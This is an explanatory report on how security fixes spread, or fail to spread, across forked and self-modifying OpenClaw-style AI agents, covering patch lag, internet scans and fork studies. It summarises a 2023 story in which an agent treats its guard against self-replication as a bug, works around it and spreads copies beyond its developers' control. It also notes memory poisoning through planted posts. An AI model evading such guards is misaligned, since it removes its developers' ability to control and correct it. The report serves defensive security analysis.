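# Whether Safety Fixes Can Reach a Fragmented Population of Forked, Self-Modifying Agents

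## What forked, self-modifying agents are and what a safety fix changes in them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It might search the web, edit a file or send a message, and it checks the result of each action before choosing the next. Many agents are open source, so anyone may download the code, change it and publish the changed version. A *fork* is a copy that someone develops separately. Some agents also change themselves by rewriting their own instructions, installing new tools or editing their own code. After a few months of forking and self-modification, thousands of people can be running programs that descend from one design but no longer match it or each other.

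Forked, self-modifying agents are hard to repair. A phone manufacturer that finds a flaw knows which phones it still supports and can send them a corrected version. Nobody has a similar list of forked agents, and a correction for the original may not fit the copies. A *safety fix* is a change meant to remove a security flaw or a harmful behaviour from an agent. Its *reach* is the share of affected copies in which the fix is present and working at a given time. No study has measured reach for forked, self-modifying agents from end to end. Researchers have measured single stages, often in ordinary software, so any overall figure relies partly on analogy.

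### The parts of an agent

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, surveyed agents that resemble OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant from November 2025, and identified their shared architecture. In their running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The program gathers the message, any relevant stored notes (such as the user's home town) and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model as text. The model returns a request to call the weather tool. The program makes the call, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then returns a request for the spreadsheet tool. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a step limit.

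A language model only produces text. The *agent harness* is the code around the model that does everything else, giving it tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) also use this term in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, while other researchers prefer "scaffold".

Instructions and memory are mostly plain text files. When an OpenClaw-style agent first starts, it asks its owner some questions and stores the answers as a description of its own name, manner and duties. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists separate files for behavioural rules, persona, facts about the owner, long-term knowledge and background chores. The harness puts them into the prompt at the start of each session, and the agent can edit them with its ordinary file tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies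 a safety rule in such a file, so later text can persuade the model to ignore it. A check in the harness code can still work regardless of what the model writes.

Tools are executable programs, such as one that sends an email. Skills are written descriptions of how to reach a goal with tools, and they can include new tools. By the time of Pirch and colleagues' 2026 survey, online marketplaces offered over a million skills.

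Four parties can alter these parts, and the table shows what each can usually change. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, while an *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter.

| Part | Owner | Original project | Model provider | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Picks which one to use | Sets the default | Retrains, replaces or withdraws it | At most switches to another |
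| Open-weight model | Retrains or replaces it | Sets the default | Publishes new versions, but cannot alter downloaded ones | Retrains it only with suitable tools and hardware |
| Harness | Edits or updates it | Releases new versions | No direct access | Edits it if it has write access |
| Instructions | Edits the files | Supplies templates | No direct access | Edits the files |
| Memory | Edits or deletes it | Decides how the harness saves it | No direct access | Writes to it routinely |
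| Tools and skills | Installs and removes them | Supplies the core set, may run a marketplace | No direct access | Installs them, sometimes builds them |

The owner has the most power over an agent but may well be unable to judge a code change. The original project's maintainers, who understand the code, can do little more than publish a fix and hope that owners install it.

### The OpenClaw family

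OpenClaw's code repository dates from 24 November 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw for an assistant named Molty, and a non-profit foundation now develops it. Its licence lets anyone copy and alter the code. By 30 January 2026 the repository had 16,578 forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and by April OpenClaw's organisation page showed about 73,100. A GitHub fork is a copy under another account, and the count doesn't measure how many people changed their copy or ever ran it.

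Related projects followed within weeks. NanoBot launched on 2 February 2026, Ecosyste.ms dates IronClaw's repository to 3 February, and PicoClaw came out on 9 February. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification scheme for agents, reports that more than 50 forks, rewrites and projects inspired by OpenClaw appeared within three months of its breakthrough.

People often use "fork" for three kinds of program. For anyone trying to deliver a fix, the most important difference between them is whether they take code changes from the original project, called the *upstream*. A *tracking fork* is a modified copy that still regularly merges upstream changes, so an OpenClaw fix should arrive with the next merge unless it conflicts with something the fork's maintainers altered. A *hard fork* is a modified copy that is developed separately, and its maintainers rarely or never take upstream changes. A *reimplementation*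 imitates another program's design without sharing its code history, so it doesn't contain the lines that an OpenClaw patch would change.

By these definitions the best-known members of the family are not forks of OpenClaw at all. *ASTELD* describes the most prominent early derivatives as fresh implementations in Python, Rust, Go and TypeScript, and the projects' own pages largely bear this out:

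- Sipeed's *PicoClaw*, in Go, is "not a fork of OpenClaw, NanoBot, or any other project", in the company's words. Sipeed took its inspiration from NanoBot, which makes PicoClaw an imitation of an imitation.
- NEAR AI's *IronClaw* is, by its developers' description, a Rust reimplementation inspired by OpenClaw. They keep a public table of which OpenClaw features it matches.
- HKUDS's *nanobot*, usually written NanoBot, is a Python assistant "inspired by OpenClaw", with about 4,000 lines of core code.
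- ZeroClaw is all Rust, according to its developers. That rules out a plain copy of OpenClaw's TypeScript, although users can import their OpenClaw memories with one command.

It is harder to tell whether NanoClaw is a fork or a reimplementation, because it is written in the same language as OpenClaw. On its *NanoClaw* site, NanoCo lists about 29,300 lines of code for NanoClaw and 434,453 for OpenClaw, but does not say whether any of NanoClaw's code came from OpenClaw. Salman and colleagues group NanoClaw with NanoBot, PicoClaw and ZeroClaw as "lightweight harnesses and reimplementations". That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for the other three.

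NanoClaw may itself be a fork, but it matters more as a source of forks. NanoCo, the company that maintains it, intends each user to have their own version. It advises users to "fork it and have your coding agent shape it to you" and says they don't need to know how to code. *ASTELD* reports an unusually high fork ratio of about 0.4 for NanoClaw. If that means forks per star (a star is a user's bookmark), it is about twice OpenClaw's figure in April.

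OpenClaw also has true forks. ClawMongo keeps OpenClaw's runtime, channels, tools and skills but moves the agent's long-term memory into a MongoDB database. Whether it is a tracking fork or a hard fork depends on how regularly its maintainers merge upstream changes, not on its label. An owner who makes a few private edits to OpenClaw and still pulls in each new version has a very small tracking fork. Other projects add restrictions around an agent without changing its code. Nvidia's NemoClaw, which Pirch and colleagues class as a wrapper, runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment, but that agent still needs its own fixes.

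The family split quickly, with most of the projects advertising something OpenClaw lacks: a codebase small enough to read, stronger isolation, or the ability to run on a ten-dollar circuit board. At least one user left because of updates. In *Swift-claw*, a post on a programming forum, a former OpenClaw user describes losing hours to updates that broke a working setup, then spending six weeks writing a replacement from scratch. This is only one anecdote, but it is worrying because fixes also arrive as updates.

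Agents with separate code can still share risks. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes prompts, skills and tools that circulate across implementations. NanoBot has been able to install skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, since 16 February 2026, so one malicious skill can harm users of both programs even though they have no code in common.

### Two kinds of self-modification

*Self-modification* is an agent's lasting change to its own code, tools, instructions, memory or model weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model's parameters plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent can improve itself by changing either one. The paper describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and model changes as slower but more stable.

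Agents in everyday use mostly change the scaffold, by adding to their memory, adjusting their instruction files and installing skills. IronClaw can build a new tool from a description, which NEAR AI advertises as a way to avoid "waiting for vendor updates". Pirch and colleagues note that agents of this generation can also modify their own code directly.

An agent can make such a change without anyone intending it, just by saving notes. OpenClaw has a periodic background run, the *heartbeat*, in which the agent checks mail, news or social feeds without a request from the user. Zhang and colleagues built a replica of a social network for agents and planted false claims where OpenClaw agents would come across them. The posts contained no hidden commands, but the agents' routine saving still carried the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 per cent, depending on the condition.

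Research systems go further and rewrite the harness. An early theoretical model, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change raised its expected utility. Proofs of that kind are out of reach for a practical agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, Sakana AI and elsewhere presented in 2025, relies on trial and error instead. It starts from a single coding agent and repeats a loop:

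1. Run: the agent attempts a set of programming tasks that have automatic tests.
2. Diagnose: a language model reads the logs of the failed attempts and proposes one improvement to the agent.
3. Edit: the agent makes that change in its own code, which produces a new version.
4. Test: the new version attempts programming tasks in its turn, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
5. Archive: the system stores a working version alongside all earlier ones, even when it scores below the best.
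6. Select: the system picks the next parent from the whole archive, favouring high scores and versions with few offspring.

The underlying language model stays fixed throughout. The archive complicates safety fixes because a single program in effect maintains its own population of forks. If a developer patches the newest version, the older versions in the archive still carry the flaw. The system may choose any of them as the next parent, and that parent's descendants will lack the patch.

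"Agentic Mess", a 2023 story by participants in the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work together on AI safety projects, raised this worry before the OpenClaw family did. A small group of open-source developers releases an agent that can edit its own working loop, with a routine to stop it from running several instances of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug and works around it with help from an outside model. Soon, slightly different copies are running on servers the developers do not control. The developers publish fragments of the code so that others can recognise and delete the copies. This works until only the copies that escape detection are left, and those multiply. The writers listed their assumptions and said the story illustrated one way to lose control and was not a forecast.

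Unlike the variants in the story, most of the 2026 variants are programs that people made on purpose and published under their own names. Their maintainers generally want security fixes, and security is IronClaw's main selling point. The obstacles are inattention, incompatible code and owners who never update, rather than programs that hide. The story was more accurate about how easy it would become to make variants. Sipeed reports that it built PicoClaw in one day and that an agent generated 95 per cent of the core code, with human review. The story's detection scheme also had a weakness that applies to the 2026 variants. A scanner that looks for OpenClaw's faulty lines will find nothing in a Rust program that repeats the same mistake.

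### Kinds of fix, and four steps

The most familiar fix is a code patch, which corrects the harness. Developers can also change instructions or permissions, as HKUDS did on 2 March 2026 when it gave NanoBot safer default access rules. A new default protects new installations, but an existing owner's settings file may still hold the old value. A third option is to change the model. If a provider changes a hosted model, every agent that uses it gets the new behaviour at once, whatever its harness. Finally, someone can withdraw a tool or skill. The security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in February 2026. A marketplace can delist such skills within minutes, but this does not uninstall them. OpenClaw's organisation also keeps a public archive of every version of ClawHub's skills, which users had forked about 1,100 times by April.

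A code patch must go through the most steps to take effect, as the heartbeat illustrates. Heartbeat runs happen in the background but share a session with the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads during them can influence its later answers. A proposal posted to OpenClaw's issue tracker on 16 February 2026 would delete heartbeat turns from the session record when the agent had found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because other background content still enters the shared session. Even if the patch were complete, four things would still have to happen in every affected copy.

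Maintainers of a tracking fork get the patch with their next merge, whether or not they understand it. IronClaw's developers would have to notice it in the tracker of another project, which has more than 100 published vulnerabilities, and realise that it applies to IronClaw. Their table of matching features would help only if someone also used it to follow fixes.

Someone then has to *fit* the fix to the other codebase, which is called *porting*. ClawMongo's maintainers might merge a heartbeat patch easily but get stuck on one that affects memory. Porting a fix to a reimplementation amounts to writing it again. HKUDS redesigned NanoBot's heartbeat in a release of 24 February, so if the flaw existed there, it was now in code that OpenClaw's developers had never seen.

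Next, owners have to *install* the result. A maintainer delivers new versions to installed copies through an *update channel*, which can require manual work from users. NanoBot's users upgrade by typing a command, and those who use WhatsApp must then delete and rebuild a separate component, because the upgrade leaves the old one in place. A channel can also be fake. In February 2026, ZeroClaw's developers warned that a fork of their project and two websites were impersonating them, and told users not to trust any software from those sources.

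Last, the copy has to keep the fix. Among copies that received a fix, *persistence* is the share in which it still works at a later time. An owner can remove the fix by restoring an old backup, and an agent that edits its own files can undo it without being asked.

Reach is then *n* × *f* × *i* × *k*, where *n* is the share of affected copies whose maintainers notice the fix, *f* is the share of those for which someone ports it, *i* is the share of those whose owners install it, and *k* is the share of those that keep it. If each share were 80 per cent, an invented figure, the fix would be working in 41 per cent of affected copies. Unmodified copies of OpenClaw don't need the fix ported, so for them *f* is 1 and the outcome depends mainly on how soon their owners install the new version.

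## How fast installed copies take a fix from their own maintainer

A safety fix spreads most easily when one project maintains the code and everyone runs it unaltered. Nobody then has to notice the fix and port it to modified code, but owners still have to install the new version, which can take months, and some never do.

### From a flaw to a repaired copy

Before a fix takes effect in an installed copy, someone has to discover the flaw, the maintainers have to release a patch, the owner has to install it, and the program has to restart, because a running program usually keeps the old code in memory. *Patch lag* is the time between a fix's release and its adoption by a given copy, so it covers installation and restart. Once the flaw is public, a copy that still lacks the fix has a *one-day vulnerability*.

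A flaw that OpenClaw's developers fixed in January 2026, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, went through all these steps. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) explains how it worked. OpenClaw's control page, which owners open in a browser, took a server address from a link, connected to that server and sent it the owner's access token without checking where the link came from. An attacker only had to get an owner to open a malicious web page. With the token, the attacker could switch off safety controls and run commands on the owner's machine.

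Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw in late January, when OpenClaw's repository was about two months old. The developers fixed it on 29 January in version 2026.1.29, three days before DepthFirst disclosed it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts*. Version 2026.1.30 fixed a separate flaw that let attackers read local files, so an owner who updated promptly on 29 January had to update again a day later.

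Owners had to install the fix and restart OpenClaw themselves. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a commentary that checks one company's findings against OpenClaw's code, lists the steps. One command installs the newest version, and a second restarts the gateway, the part of the harness that passes messages between the owner, the model and the tools. Owners who run OpenClaw in a Docker container have to download a new image and rebuild the container. An owner who runs only the first command may have the repaired files on disk while the faulty version keeps running.

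The university also told owners to replace their tokens and passwords if they had visited untrusted sites with a vulnerable version, since an update doesn't stop someone from using a token they have already stolen. In the same notice, it advised against automatic downloads from npm, the package registry that distributes OpenClaw, because attackers had slipped malicious code into several npm packages in late 2025. It recommended reviewing every package first, which is sensible but also delays every genuine fix.

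### The adoption curve

A simple model describes how a fix spreads through installed copies:

U(t) = C(1 − 2^(−t/h))

U(t) is the share of copies that have the fix *t* days after its release. C is the ceiling, the share that will ever update. The half-life *h* is the time it takes half of the copies that will ever update to do so. In each further half-life, half of those still to update do so.

With an illustrative half-life of 45 days, two half-lives have passed by day 90, so a quarter of the willing owners have yet to update. If everyone updates eventually (C = 1), 75 per cent of copies have the fix by then. If one owner in ten never updates (C = 0.9), 67.5 per cent do (0.9 × 75). The table compares two ways to improve on the second case.

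| | Day 7 | Day 90 | Day 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.9, h = 45 days | 9.2% | 67.5% | 89.6% |
| Twice as fast: C = 0.9, h = 22.5 days | 17.5% | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| Everyone updates: C = 1, h = 45 days | 10.2% | 75.0% | 99.6% |

Doubling the speed adds 17 percentage points to the patched share by day 90 but less than half a point by day 360. Raising the ceiling does little in the first week but adds 10 points by day 360. The unpatched share is (1 − C) + C × 2^(−t/h), where C is the ceiling, t is the time since release and h is the half-life. Only the second term shrinks with time, because the copies in the first term never update. An attacker who can wait a year can therefore still target those copies, however quickly the others updated. Speed matters more against an attacker who strikes in the first week, although even the faster population has more than 80 per cent of its copies unpatched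 on day 7.

The model assumes that all willing owners are equally likely to update on any given day. Some actually update within hours and others only when something breaks, so a real curve tends to rise faster at first and then flatten. The ceiling is also hard to measure early, because after three months a slow owner looks the same as one who will never update. Some owners who never update may be impossible to contact.

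### Patch lag and attacks in other software

*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), the classic large measurement, used five years of data from 8.4 million computers to follow 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten desktop programs, including browsers and document readers. By the time attack code for a flaw appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14 per cent. Patching was faster for programs that updated automatically and on computers belonging to security analysts. The data are well over a decade old, but they come from installed copies, and no one has such data for OpenClaw.

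Some installed copies of Log4j, a logging library used in a great many Java programs, stayed vulnerable for longer. A severe flaw in the library became public in December 2021. The security company Tenable found it on about 10 per cent of the systems it checked that month and on 2.5 per cent in October 2022. Assuming every system would eventually be fixed, that is a half-life of about five months. Log4j is harder to fix than an unmodified agent, because many owners had to wait for the makers of each affected program to release their own update.

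Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it covered in firewalls, VPN gateways and similar devices at the edge of a network during the year, with a median time of 32 days. A year is too short to show how many will eventually be fixed, but the result is worrying because these organisations often have staff whose job is to install patches, and most owners of a personal assistant do not.

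Attackers are often faster. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, first learned of attacks on 432 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025. For 32.1 per cent of them, the attacks began on or before the day the vulnerability was published. The share of all vulnerabilities attacked this quickly is smaller, because most are never exploited. But when one is, even an owner who updates promptly can be too late. OpenClaw's three-day head start on CVE-2026-25253 would have protected about 4 per cent of copies under the illustrative values of C = 0.9 and h = 45 days.

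Attackers seem to move similarly fast against OpenClaw. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual network port and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to downgrade the decoy to a pre-patch protocol version. On 4 February, the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation of CVE-2026-25253. Later that month, SecurityWeek reported that attackers were still exploiting the flaws in older versions.

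### Several new advisories a day

A curve for a single fix understates the work for OpenClaw's owners, because new fixes kept arriving. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging patches for the first group, and 247 more arrived by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) counted 602 by 15 May.

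The two totals imply 132 new advisories in 30 days, or more than four a day. The exact pace is uncertain because the counts may follow different rules. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) gives just over 535 for 11 May, and a rise to 602 in the next four days would be unusually large. The institute also estimates a pace of more than four a day.

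At that pace, an owner who updated every 45 days would be nearly 200 advisories behind just before each update. Catching up could take fewer updates than that, since one release can fix many flaws, and plenty of advisories concern features that a given owner doesn't use. Under these conditions, updating regularly matters more than installing any one patch.

Regular updating also has drawbacks. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, moved users' stored sessions into a different database format and rebuilt the browser app. In *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, Pogorelec (2026) told owners to make a backup first. An owner who only wants a security fix may hesitate to install such a release, especially after losing hours to broken updates, as the former user did.

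The developers have since offered fixes in a long-term support version, which projects usually keep stable by adding little else. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, and the developers put the repairs into both version 2026.8.1 and the long-term support version, 2026.7.33. The long-term support version could raise the ceiling C by keeping cautious owners updating, but nobody has measured whether it did.

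### What the scans of exposed copies counted

Several security companies scan the internet for OpenClaw's control page, and their results are the closest available substitute for a census. Three properties of a copy are easy to confuse. It is *reachable* if a stranger can get a response from it over the internet, *outdated* if it lacks the fix, and *exploitable* if an attacker could use the flaw against it. An updated copy on a public server is reachable but not outdated. An old copy on a laptop may accept only local connections and still be exploitable, because CVE-2026-25253 worked through the owner's browser.

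The main scans are by Censys (*OpenClaw in the Wild*), Hunt.io (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026), Cruz for the company Bitsight (daily scans), and SecurityScorecard (*How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*). A CyberDesserts blog post, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), adds a later search of Censys data. The highest figure is from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, an article that also promotes a commercial hosting service for agents.

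| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages titled with one of the two earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | 17,470 | Pages titled with any of the three names |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct copies seen at least once on the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Over 40,000 | Exposed copies found in the first 24 hours of scanning |
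| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Copies that responded on any of four ports |
| *ASTELD* | Spring | Over 500,000 | "Internet-facing" copies, a figure relayed from elsewhere |
| fanweixiao | Undated | 605,904 | Copies listed as publicly reachable |

All of these are counts of reachable copies, and much of the variation comes from differences in method. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found 24,034 copies by page title and 40,214 once it also matched the page's icon. Hunt.io found fewer than half of its copies on the default port, so a scan of that port alone, like Cruz's, misses many. Cruz's total also includes copies that had gone offline by the end of the period. The two largest figures are a poor basis for an estimate because it is unclear how they were collected.

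The scans also largely miss copies on home computers. When someone installs OpenClaw directly on a computer, it accepts only local connections by default, whereas the standard Docker setup listens on the network. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 addresses and found that 98.6 per cent belonged to hosting or cloud companies. People who run OpenClaw at home might update more or less often than people who rent servers.

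Censys found that most reachable copies required an access token. But when Cruz tested this protection, OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

The figures for vulnerable copies are even less consistent. SecurityScorecard's own page puts the share at 35.4 per cent, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63 per cent for the same company's research. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* lists 12,812 copies open to remote takeover, or 32 per cent of 40,214. It also reports that 78 per cent of the copies still carried an earlier name, which suggests that they were outdated. SecurityScorecard must have applied some test beyond being outdated to count a copy as vulnerable, so none of these percentages measures the share without a given fix.

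CyberDesserts argues that exposure fell by about 53 per cent between February and the end of March, comparing a SecurityScorecard peak of 135,000 with the 63,070 copies in Censys data. Censys' own figures rose from 21,639 to 63,070, although the two searches used different criteria. Even a real fall would be weak evidence of patching because, as CyberDesserts points out, a copy disappears from the count when its owner closes the port, even if the program is unchanged.

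### Which versions were running

The project's name changes roughly indicate which version a copy is running. Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 29 January, the date of the fix for CVE-2026-25253. A copy whose control page shows either older name almost certainly lacks that fix, while one whose page shows OpenClaw may have it. Five days after the fix, 8.8 per cent of copies in Hunt.io's data had the new name. The share was 22 per cent after eleven days, according to SecurityScorecard's report of 9 February.

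Those two points don't establish an adoption curve, because the number of old copies doesn't appear to have fallen between them. Hunt.io's percentages imply about 15,900 copies under the older names, and SecurityScorecard's imply at least 18,700, or 31,400 if they apply to its full total. The companies searched in different ways, so the higher count doesn't prove that old copies became more common. But new installations could account for the whole rise in the share, even if no existing owner updated.

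Cruz's daily scans are better evidence because the method stayed the same. Clawdbot copies declined as expected, but Moltbot copies kept increasing after the change to OpenClaw, and Cruz could not find out why people were still installing an outdated version. This mattered for security because the first OpenClaw release removed the option to run the gateway without authentication. Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard saw a similar pattern in the total number of exposed OpenClaw copies, which was increasing. He said that in an ordinary vulnerability scan, the first count is the highest and later counts fall as owners patch.

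Even a specialist like Hunt.io mistook Clawdbot and Moltbot for forks of OpenClaw, when the copies with those names were old versions of the same program. Hunt.io suggested that Clawdbot's large share made it the variant most likely to get a timely patch. It also labelled every copy it found as vulnerable, including those with the new name. Its description of CVE-2026-25253 as an unprotected page for exporting credentials conflicts with the University of Toronto's account.

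There is no reliable adoption curve for OpenClaw. The available data give only a rough upper limit of about 22 per cent of exposed copies with the fix after eleven days, and that figure includes new installations. The illustrative curve with a ceiling of C = 0.9 and a half-life of h = 45 days gives 14 per cent for the same day. The half-life could therefore be 45 days or much longer, and the ceiling can't be estimated from eleven days of data.

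Researchers could have measured directly how fast installed copies update. The script files on OpenClaw's control page have different names in each release, so the names identify the version. Hunt.io found 8,164 copies by searching for these names, but its total combines eleven file names instead of counting each version separately. Until the end of March, the control page also showed its version number to visitors. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) records this as a minor security flaw, which the developers fixed in version 2026.3.31.

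That fix probably makes later measurements harder, because only copies that have not updated still announce their version. Researchers could treat an announced version as a sign of an old copy, but they would then have to scan the same copies repeatedly and find some way to tell whether one that stopped responding had gone behind a firewall or been switched off.

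## How often forks take fixes from the original project

The owner of a forked agent can install every update on the day it comes out and still lack a fix, because the fork's maintainers first have to take the fix from the original project. Some do so within days, some take years, and some never do. Studies of other software report very different rates for each outcome, largely because they count different forks and fixes.

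### How a fork inherits a flaw

OpenClaw and most other open-source projects keep their code in Git, a system that records every change. Each recorded change is a *commit*. Git links it to the commit before it, its parent, and computes an identifier from the change, the parent, the author and the dates. A project's history is therefore a chain of commits, and a fork starts as a copy of that chain. In this small example, an upstream developer accidentally introduces a flaw in commit B and fixes it in commit D:

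```
Upstream:  A --- B --- C --- D --- E
               (flaw)   \  (fix)
Fork:                     X --- Y
```

Someone forked the project at C, so the fork contains B and its flaw. X and Y are the fork maintainers' own changes. The original project added the fix after the split, so the fork lacks it until someone copies it over. A fork made at A would never have had the flaw, and one made at E would have started with the fix.

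Git offers three ways to bring D across:

- *Merging* joins the two histories. Git creates a new commit with two parents, Y and E, and the fork gets everything upstream did in the meantime. If both sides changed the same lines, someone has to choose between them and can discard the fix by mistake.
- *Cherry-picking* copies one commit. The fork gets the change in D but not the one in E. The copy has a new identifier because it has a different parent.
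- *Rebasing* moves the fork's own changes to a newer starting point. Git starts from E and reapplies X and Y on top of it, as new commits with new identifiers.

Rebasing, like merging, brings in fixes that the fork's maintainers have never heard of, whereas cherry-picking works only for fixes that someone has noticed.

NanoClaw's owners can merge, rebase or cherry-pick upstream changes. According to NanoClaw's update instructions, the owner types one command, and a coding agent merges the changes into a separate copy of the code and tests the result. The agent switches to the new version only after the owner agrees, and it restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks. It rebases only on request and cherry-picks only commits the owner lists. For heavily customised copies, another command records the owner's changes and reproduces them on a fresh copy of upstream.

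These tools make updating much easier, but the owner still has to run them. *ASTELD* counted about 12,600 GitHub forks of NanoClaw in late April 2026, and it is unknown how many of their owners have ever run the tools.

### Why vulnerability databases miss forks

A fork's maintainers might look for missing fixes by searching for their code in a public vulnerability database. OSV, a large database of flaws in open-source software, records which commit introduced a flaw and which one fixed it. It then labels every commit between the two as vulnerable, but only in the repository named in the vulnerability report. In the example, B and C get the label. A search for Y, the fork's current version, finds nothing because Y doesn't exist upstream, and the maintainers could easily mistake that for a sign that Y is safe.

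*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe flaw that was fixed in QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, but not in PANDA, a tool for analysing software. PANDA started as a hard fork of QEMU and has developed separately for over a decade. It inherited the flaw, CVE-2019-13164, which was already present in QEMU's first Git commit. PANDA's developers rarely take upstream commits and did not take QEMU's fix. The vulnerability report names only QEMU, so OSV's search never covered PANDA.

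Lefeuvre and colleagues search all public code as if it had a single history. They use Software Heritage, an archive of more than 5 billion commits that stores each commit only once, even if many repositories contain it. Forks are therefore connected through the commits they share. The search starts at the commit that introduced a flaw and follows all its descendants. It counts a commit as patched if the commit is the fix or has a patched parent, and presumes the rest are vulnerable. In the example, it would find X and Y.

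The same search would be incomplete for OpenClaw if it relied on OSV's records. Zhang and colleagues collected the 602 OpenClaw advisories published by 15 May, but could not recover the fixing commit for 130 of them (22 per cent) through OSV. For those advisories, the search would have no commit to look for in a fork's history.

### How many forks lack a fix

Lefeuvre and colleagues started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks that had added at least one presumed vulnerable commit of their own. The forks were unevenly distributed, averaging 432 per repository with a median of 5. In 1.7 million of these forks, or 77.7 per cent, the latest version of at least one branch (a parallel line of work within a repository) still lacked a fix.

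A fork counts towards the 77.7 per cent if it is missing even one fix, so the figure is not the share of fixes that forks miss. The 1.7 million forks had about 53.5 million presumed missing fixes, or roughly 30 each. Many of these forks are probably personal copies that nobody runs. The search also detected a cherry-picked fix only when the commit message mentioned the copying, so some of the forks it flagged already had the fix.

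The researchers then narrowed the results to cases they could check by hand. In the table, each pair is one fork and one vulnerability.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Forks with an unpatched latest version | 1.7 million forks |
| Keep forks with over 100 stars and over 10 forks of their own | 1,364 forks, with 30,665 pairs |
| Keep severe vulnerabilities on the main branch of recently active forks | 1,040 pairs |
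| Drop pairs in which the fork no longer has every file that the fix changes | 586 pairs |
| Drop unclear records and fixes that the fork had cherry-picked | 195 pairs, in 41 forks |
| Read the code | 135 pairs confirmed to lack the fix |

In the other 60 pairs, the fork had an equivalent patch. One fork accounts for 100 of the 195 pairs. Without that fork and one other outlier, the confirmed share falls from 69 to 60 per cent. For the confirmed pairs, the audit established that the fix was missing, but not that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The maintainer of Sony's Linux fork for Xperia phones, for example, pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors don't affect phones with ARM processors, even though the faulty code is present.

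Popular forks were better patched than their histories suggested. Lefeuvre and colleagues report that without the extra check for cherry-picked fixes, only 41 per cent of the flagged pairs would have been correct. That implies about 330 flagged pairs, and in nearly 200 of them the maintainers had already applied the fix or an equivalent. The 41 per cent can't be used to correct the figure of 1.7 million forks, because it comes from popular forks, whose maintainers may well cherry-pick more than most. It also measures pairs rather than forks, and a fork with 30 presumed missing fixes still counts if only one of them is really missing.

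The researchers contacted the maintainers of the affected forks and received 13 replies. Nine confirmed the vulnerability and four said the fork was not vulnerable. The maintainers of Sony's fork repaired it within days, but most replies came from less active projects whose maintainers accepted the problem but lacked the people to fix it. The sample is small, and maintainers who answer such messages are probably more attentive than average. Even so, the replies suggest that better warnings would not be enough for many forks.

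### How long active forks take

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much shorter delays. They collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular GitHub projects and kept the 3,820 that were clearly active, meaning those with new commits within the past year, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of their own.

The researchers then traced 33,767 commits from when a fork's developer wrote them, through acceptance upstream, to adoption by the last fork that took them. The median time was 3.17 days, and 90 per cent of the commits took no more than 50.48 days. The last stage, in which other forks pull the change from upstream, accounted for 72.9 per cent of the delay. Frequent pulling didn't always keep a fork current, as 414 forks that had pulled more than 1,000 times still had an average delay of over ten days.

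These commits start in a fork, so a fix written by the original project's developers would skip the first two stages and might arrive slightly sooner. But the three-day median covers only commits that forks eventually pulled. If forks pulled 30 out of 100 fixes after three days each and ignored the other 70, the median would still be three days. In terms of the adoption curve for installed copies, the study gives a rough idea of the half-life but doesn't measure the ceiling.

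The sample also leaves out dormant forks and lightly modified copies that mostly follow the original project. The researchers could not identify fixes that maintainers had ported by hand.

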